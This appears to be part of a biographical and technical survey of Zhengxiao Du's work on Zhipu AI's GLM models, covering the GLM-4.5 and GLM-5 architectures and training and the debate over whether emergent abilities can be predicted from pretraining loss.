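Du and Aohan Zeng shared equal first authorship of *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024), which turned GLM-4-9B into a chatbot that takes spoken input and replies in speech. The team represented each second of speech as 12.5 tokens and trained the model on 1 trillion tokens of speech and text. Recorded speech is scarce compared with text, so they replaced parts of ordinary text with synthetic speech tokens, which let the model connect the two. When it answers, the model alternates between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens. The text guides the speech, and the audio can start after 10 speech tokens, before the written answer is complete.

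### The end of blank infilling

The GLM reports narrow down when the models stopped training on blank infilling, Du's original task, but do not give a date. Blank infilling still made up 95% of GLM-130B's training in 2022. The 2024 ChatGLM report describes it as a feature of the original architecture. GLM-4 kept the two-part position numbers that Du and colleagues had designed for filling gaps, but the report does not specify GLM-4's training task. Later in 2024, Zeng and colleagues describe the model in *GLM-4-Voice* as an autoregressive Transformer and use next-token prediction for speech.

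*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on the next major model, does not mention blank infilling in its account of pretraining. However, the team applied a related method, fill-in-the-middle, to all the source code in its training data. This method moves the middle of a document to the end, so that the model is given the beginning and the end before it writes the middle. It serves much the same purpose as a single long blank in GLM, but the model processes everything from left to right. The team had therefore stopped using blank infilling as its general pretraining task by GLM-4.5 at the latest, and perhaps a year or two earlier.

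### The base models of GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, was the first GLM with a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 160 small networks, called experts. A router selects eight of them for each token, and every token also passes through one additional shared expert. This lets the model have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. GLM-5 followed in February 2026 with twice as many parameters.

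| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 355 billion | 744 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 32 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 23 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
| Experts per layer | 160 | 256 |
| Longest text in base-model training | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Du's place in the contributor list | One of 22 core contributors | Fourth of seven tech leads |

Most of GLM-4.5's training data came from English and Chinese web pages, which the team sorted by quality. It discarded the lowest group and used the highest more than three times. Many high-scoring pages were near-copies that websites had generated from templates, so the team added a filter that compares documents by meaning. The team graded source code in a similar way.

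Pretraining had two stages, the first on general text and the second with more code, mathematics and science. Next came what the team calls mid-training, on smaller and more specialised collections. The model first trained on whole software projects, with related files joined together, and then on worked solutions that another model had written. Last, it trained on long documents and synthetic records of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The length of the training texts rose from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 during training.

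GLM-4.5 has more and narrower layers than comparable models because the team found that depth improved reasoning. It also has 96 attention heads, which compute in parallel how much each token draws on the others. This is about two and a half times the usual number for its width. The extra heads raised scores on reasoning tests without lowering the training loss. That result seems to conflict with Du's 2024 loss study, which found that models with equal loss performed equally well, although that study compared models of different sizes and training lengths rather than different numbers of heads.

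GLM-4.5's base model had mixed results. On one coding test, it led the open base models in the team's comparison, with 28.1% against 26.3% for Kimi K2. On GSM8K, it came last of five, with 79.4% against 87.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the next lowest. The team notes that it had not trained this model on instruction data. After post-training, GLM-4.5 solved 98.2% of the problems on a harder mathematics set, so post-training contributed a great deal to its skill in mathematics.

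To make the finished GLM-4.5, the team trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and conversation, then trained a single model on their outputs. Each of these experts is a complete model, unlike the small networks inside each layer, which are also called experts. On SafetyBench, GLM-4.5 scored 89.9, close to GPT-4.1's 89.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90.5. Its weakest category was again unfairness and bias, at 77.4.

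For GLM-5, the team expanded each stage. Pretraining covered 27 trillion tokens, and mid-training added about 1.5 trillion more. The mid-training data included about 10 million software problems paired with the code changes submitted to fix them. The team also used a new classifier to search medium-quality pages for rare factual knowledge.

The main architectural change was in attention. In an ordinary Transformer, every token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. GLM-5 uses a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which a small component, the indexer, selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens. The team added it after mid-training, first training the indexer and then adapting the whole model on 20 billion tokens, compared with the 944 billion that DeepSeek had used. According to *GLM-5*, the method cuts the computation for attention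 on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The team calls it "lossless by construction", but in its own tests on texts of 128,000 tokens, the score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on one question-answering set and fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on another.

GLM-5's post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and finally on general conversation. As with ChatGLM, later stages weakened skills learned earlier, so the team finished by training GLM-5 to imitate its own earlier checkpoints, using each checkpoint for the kind of task it had been trained on. The team also returned to using human-written answers as examples of style, because training on generated text alone had made the responses wordy and formulaic.

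GLM-5 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 42 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. It was the first model with downloadable weights to reach 50. The improvement was much smaller on SWE-rebench, which tests models on recent software problems whose answers they are unlikely to have seen. GLM-5 solved 42.1% of the problems and GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, a difference within the margin of error, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 52.9%.

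*GLM-4.5* lists its core contributors alphabetically, so Du's position near the end does not indicate rank. Its four tech leads were Aohan Zeng, Xin Lv, Qinkai Zheng and Zhenyu Hou, although Du was already co-leading the base model group, according to the homepage. *GLM-5* lists its seven tech leads in non-alphabetical order, but does not explain the order or what each person did. Zeng comes first in both lists of tech leads, and Dong appears among the advisers. Zeng and Dong both worked with Du on GLM-130B, ChatGLM-RLHF, GLM-4-Voice and the 2024 loss study. Along with Tang, they were Du's most constant collaborators at the company.

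### From GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.4

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists GLM-5.1 as released on 7 April 2026. GLM-5.2 followed in June and accepts up to 1 million tokens of input. In *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, Shen (2026) described GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese model to rank among the top three worldwide on a major benchmark.

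GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026), so its gains in coding and cybersecurity came from post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company used the same post-training method as for GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. The company held back the weights for about two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index on 18 August, level with Kimi K3, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

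GLM-5.4, which can also process images, appeared in Zhipu AI's coding subscription on 23 November. TechNode reported that a member of the company's operations team told users the company had spent three months scaling up both the model's size and a "Loop Transformer" approach. That term usually refers to a network that passes its input through the same layers several times. The company had not yet published a technical description, parameter count or benchmark results.

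The February contributor list in *GLM-5* is the latest known to name Du. When GLM-5.2 came out, the models' *GLM-5* code page still referred readers to that technical report. Du's post makes it likely that Du had some involvement in the base model of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but no published credit confirms it.

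## Pretraining loss, emergent abilities and Du's stated views on scaling

ChatGLM2-6B matched the much larger GLM-130B on MMLU, so size alone does not determine what a language model can do. Du, Aohan Zeng, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang proposed pretraining loss as a better guide in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du was first author of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and contributed to a dispute that had begun two years earlier.

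*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On MMLU, one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while versions with 70 to 280 billion did much better. GPT-3's arithmetic scores stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters. The smaller models' results gave no reason to expect these improvements.

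Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the critical size. They also plotted some abilities against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is calculated directly from the loss, so this anticipated Du's approach, but they treated perplexity as one of several related measures of scale.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so gradual improvement looks like a sudden jump on a graph. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers gave partial credit for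 correct digits in addition problems, the jump became a gradual rise. It also reported that other scientists did not think this ruled out emergence altogether.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete, because they also saw emergence on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice accuracy still counts each answer as simply right or wrong, so a model's probability for the correct option can rise for a long time before that option becomes the most likely and accuracy improves.

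### Training more than 30 models

Du and colleagues had to test the link between pretraining loss and test scores by experiment, because pretraining loss is an average over all the text in the corpus. A model's probability of giving a correct answer y to a prompt x is e raised to minus its loss on that answer, but a model might lower its average loss by improving on web pages without improving on exam questions. Two models with the same average could also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar text.

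Du and his colleagues trained all their models on the same four-to-one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and nearly the same architecture as LLaMA, a series of open models from Meta. Most of the evidence came from three large runs: models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies. The largest run used 2,048 graphics processors for 20 days, so few university groups could have repeated the experiment.

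Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These separate runs were necessary because developers usually reduce the learning rate during training. A copy saved halfway through a long run has not had the final reduction, so it may be worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point.

The 12 tests covered six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese. The table shows the correlation between scores and loss in the three large runs. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rose in an exact straight line as the loss fell.

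| Test | Task | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing what happens next | −0.994 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.988 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.963 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in English | −0.903 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | −0.884 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | −0.874 |
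| GSM8K-Chinese | The same problems in Chinese | −0.829 |

### Equal loss and the threshold at 2.2

On every test, the three large models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. Two models with the same loss scored almost the same, even if one had several times as many parameters and had needed far less text to reach that loss. The 28 smaller models largely followed common curves too. Loss predicted scores better than computing power did, since the models separated into different curves on most tasks when the team plotted scores against computing power.

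Du and colleagues also checked this result on models that others had trained. For LLaMA, they read the values off the graphs in Meta's paper. Most points again lay on one curve, but the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, did worse than smaller models at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. They suggest this may be because Meta smoothed its graphs, but they could not check. Pythia, a set of open models published with copies saved during training, fitted the pattern on all six tests used.

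The second finding is that on the last four tests in the table, all three large models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9), and then their scores began to rise. On the other eight tests, scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues attributed the difference to difficulty, since RACE has much the same format as MMLU but supplies the passage that contains the answer. They found similar turning points on three tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, all from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

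The evidence for the threshold is narrower than the evidence for the common curve, because the figure of 2.2 is based on three training runs on one corpus. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four difficult tests, so their results fit a threshold but do not show where it is. Pythia and LLaMA could not help locate it either, because even the largest Pythia model failed to beat chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released the intermediate LLaMA models.

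### The reply to Schaeffer

To answer the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used themselves. For each question it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities p and the right answers y, where y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others:

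Brier score = Σ (y − p)²

The team then averaged this over all questions. Lower is better, and the score can improve even if a model has learned nothing about the questions. Take a model that always gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. Its score on every question is

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75

A model that always assigns a probability of 1 to option A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 1 + 1 = 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. This is twice the first model's Brier score of 0.75, although neither model's predictions depend on the question. When the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, 0.75 is the best score such a model can get.

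In the experiment, the Brier score dropped below 0.75 only when the loss reached about 2.2, although it had been falling before that threshold, which might have looked like steady progress. The probability of the correct option also started to rise only at that loss. This second result is perhaps more convincing, because a model that ignores the question gives the correct option an average probability of 0.25, however it divides its probabilities.

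Du and colleagues made the same argument about earlier results. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown the Brier score improving smoothly on four BIG-Bench tasks. Du's team suspected from the low values that each score had been divided by the number of options. If so, guessing would give 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest model did better. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues had found in 2023 that models' perplexity on correct answers fell smoothly during training. But their perplexity on wrong answers also fell, and the two diverged only towards the end. A model that assigns a higher probability to every option has become more familiar with the style of the test but still cannot identify the correct answer.

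This is a good answer for multiple-choice exams, but it does not address the whole objection. The team did not try continuous measures on GSM8K, where a model must complete several steps and scores only if the final number is right. On such tests, small improvements can add up to an apparent jump. The curves Du and colleagues report also bend at the threshold and then rise gradually, so they do not show the near-instant change that Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain. They do support the claim that some progress is hard to foresee, because the flat part of the curve does not indicate where the rise will begin.

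### A definition based on loss

Du and colleagues rewrote Wei's definition with loss in place of size. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If L is the loss, η the threshold and 0 the score for guessing, performance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls.

The older definition follows from this one if the amount of training text is fixed. Earlier research on scaling had found that the loss of a model with N parameters is then roughly

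L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the level that the loss approaches as the model grows, and N₀ and α are constants estimated from experiments. The ability appears when L(N) falls below η, which means that (N₀/N)^α must be smaller than η − L∞. Solving for N gives

N > N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose that η is 2.2, as in the experiments, and that L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.25, which are illustrative values. The model then needs more than 0.5⁻⁴ = 16 times N₀ parameters to acquire the ability. Researchers who trained a series of models on the same amount of text would see the ability appear at that size and might well conclude that size was the cause. If more text brought L∞ down to 1.6, about 8 times N₀ would be enough. A small model with plenty of training can therefore overtake a larger one, as LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version did when it beat GPT-3 on MMLU. If L∞ were above 2.2, no model of any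 size would acquire the ability from that amount of text.

Lowering the threshold η from 2.2 to 2.1 in the example raises the required size from 16 to 39 times N₀, so a small error in the measured threshold would greatly change any forecast.

Almost any ability also meets the definition, because it is absent at some high loss and present at a lower one. An untrained network guesses on every test, including HellaSwag. The eight easier tests may therefore measure emergent abilities too, with thresholds that the models had already passed when the team first tested them. The four difficult tests differ because their threshold happened to lie within the range of losses that the team measured.

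Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different projects are not directly comparable. A tokenizer that divides text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions, and some collections of text are easier to predict than others, so the loss of 2.2 is specific to their tokenizer and corpus. They suggest testing all models on one public corpus, with a correction for the tokenizer. They also acknowledge that they did not test mixture-of-experts models, the design that Zhipu AI later adopted for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, or networks other than Transformers.

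### Later tests of the loss account

Surveys vary in how much attention they give the paper. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents Du's findings alongside those of Schaeffer and colleagues, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the dispute as between Wei's group and Schaeffer's. Experiments on how loss relates to performance are more informative responses to the paper.

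The largest of them supports Du's first finding and extends it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They measured each model's loss on general text, L_text, and its loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_test, and found that the two were related by

L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the E terms are the lowest losses attainable and K and κ are fitted constants. Model size and training settings had little or no effect on the curve, and the tokenizer only a minor one. Even Mamba, which is not a Transformer, followed nearly the same curve as LLaMA-type models trained on the same text. That fills one of the gaps that Du and colleagues had left.

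Changing the training text, however, shifted the whole curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues made the models' losses comparable by measuring them all on the same general text and correcting for the tokenizer, much as Du's team had suggested. Models with equal losses still performed differently if they had learned from different data, so a threshold measured on one corpus may not apply to another. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports a similar result for open models from different developers, which could have the same average loss but different MMLU scores.

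The study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues cannot show whether thresholds exist, because it measures loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. On one set of science questions, Mamba never did better than chance, although its loss on the correct answers fell smoothly along the curve. Schaeffer's side could cite this as progress that accuracy doesn't show, but Du's reply to Xia also applies here, because the loss on the wrong answers may have fallen just as fast.

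Fine-tuning weakens the link between loss and performance further. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small. Lower pretraining loss tended to go with better results, but models with similar loss sometimes differed on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, and the setting that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best final model. Du and colleagues had tested only base models and made no claim about fine-tuned ones, but performance after fine-tuning matters more to a company that sells chatbots and coding tools.

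Developers now also change the training text during pretraining. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters through five stages of pretraining. Its success rate at fixing software problems rose from 10% to 27% during the third stage, when the team first added records of agents at work. The team also lengthened the training texts at that stage, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Both changed the training data, which Du's experiment had deliberately held constant. GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 went through similar stages, so a single curve of loss against performance is unlikely to describe their whole training.

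Chance may also produce apparent jumps. A random seed determines a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training examples, and most researchers train a large model with only one seed. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), runs with different seeds can split into two groups, one that acquires an ability and one that does not, while the average over many runs changes gradually. With only one run per model size, a gradual rise in the probability of acquiring an ability could therefore look like a sudden jump. Du and colleagues report a single run for each of their three large models, but all three began to improve at a loss of about 2.2. If chance had determined when they improved, those losses would probably have differed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer's criticism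 of accuracy scores but still reports abrupt changes inside small networks, so better measurement does not always remove the discontinuity.

Du and colleagues had concluded that extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss is not enough to predict emergent abilities. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) cite Du's chance-level results for small models as the problem they set out to solve. On one set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters fell as training went on. Koh and colleagues therefore measured how well the small model predicted each token of a much stronger model's written solution, instead of scoring the small model's own answers. They gave more weight to tokens to which the stronger model had assigned higher probability.

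With this measure, a model of 1 billion parameters tracked the results of models with 13 and 32 billion on six sets of reasoning, knowledge and coding problems, with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Small models evidently contain information about later abilities that their accuracy does not show, which supports Schaeffer's view that part of the unpredictability comes from the measure. But Koh and colleagues fitted their curves to results from the large models at various points in training, so their work does not show that someone with only small models could have predicted the threshold at 2.2. The method can estimate the effect of a different data set or a longer run, and it worked when they transferred a curve to a second data set.

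### Statements on scaling

The paper contains the clearest published comments on scaling under Du's name, though he made them jointly with three co-authors. In the introduction, they write that lowering the loss with larger models and more data "may enable new abilities". In the limitations section, they add that the paper is not a "push to expand model sizes and data sizes" beyond current scales, and that further tipping points are not guaranteed. In an appendix, they warn that companies might waste computing power pursuing new emergent abilities, because past trends need not hold for larger models. They also write there that developers can combine the findings with known scaling laws to estimate how much computation a given level of performance will require.

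The authors are concerned here with wasted resources. They do not discuss whether an unexpected ability could be dangerous, or what a developer should do on finding one. Du's homepage lists improving the "general intelligence" of pretrained language models as the main research interest and cites the 2024 paper as an example, but does not discuss risks or regulation. A limited search in English and Chinese found no talk, interview or post in which Du discusses AI capabilities, safety or governance.
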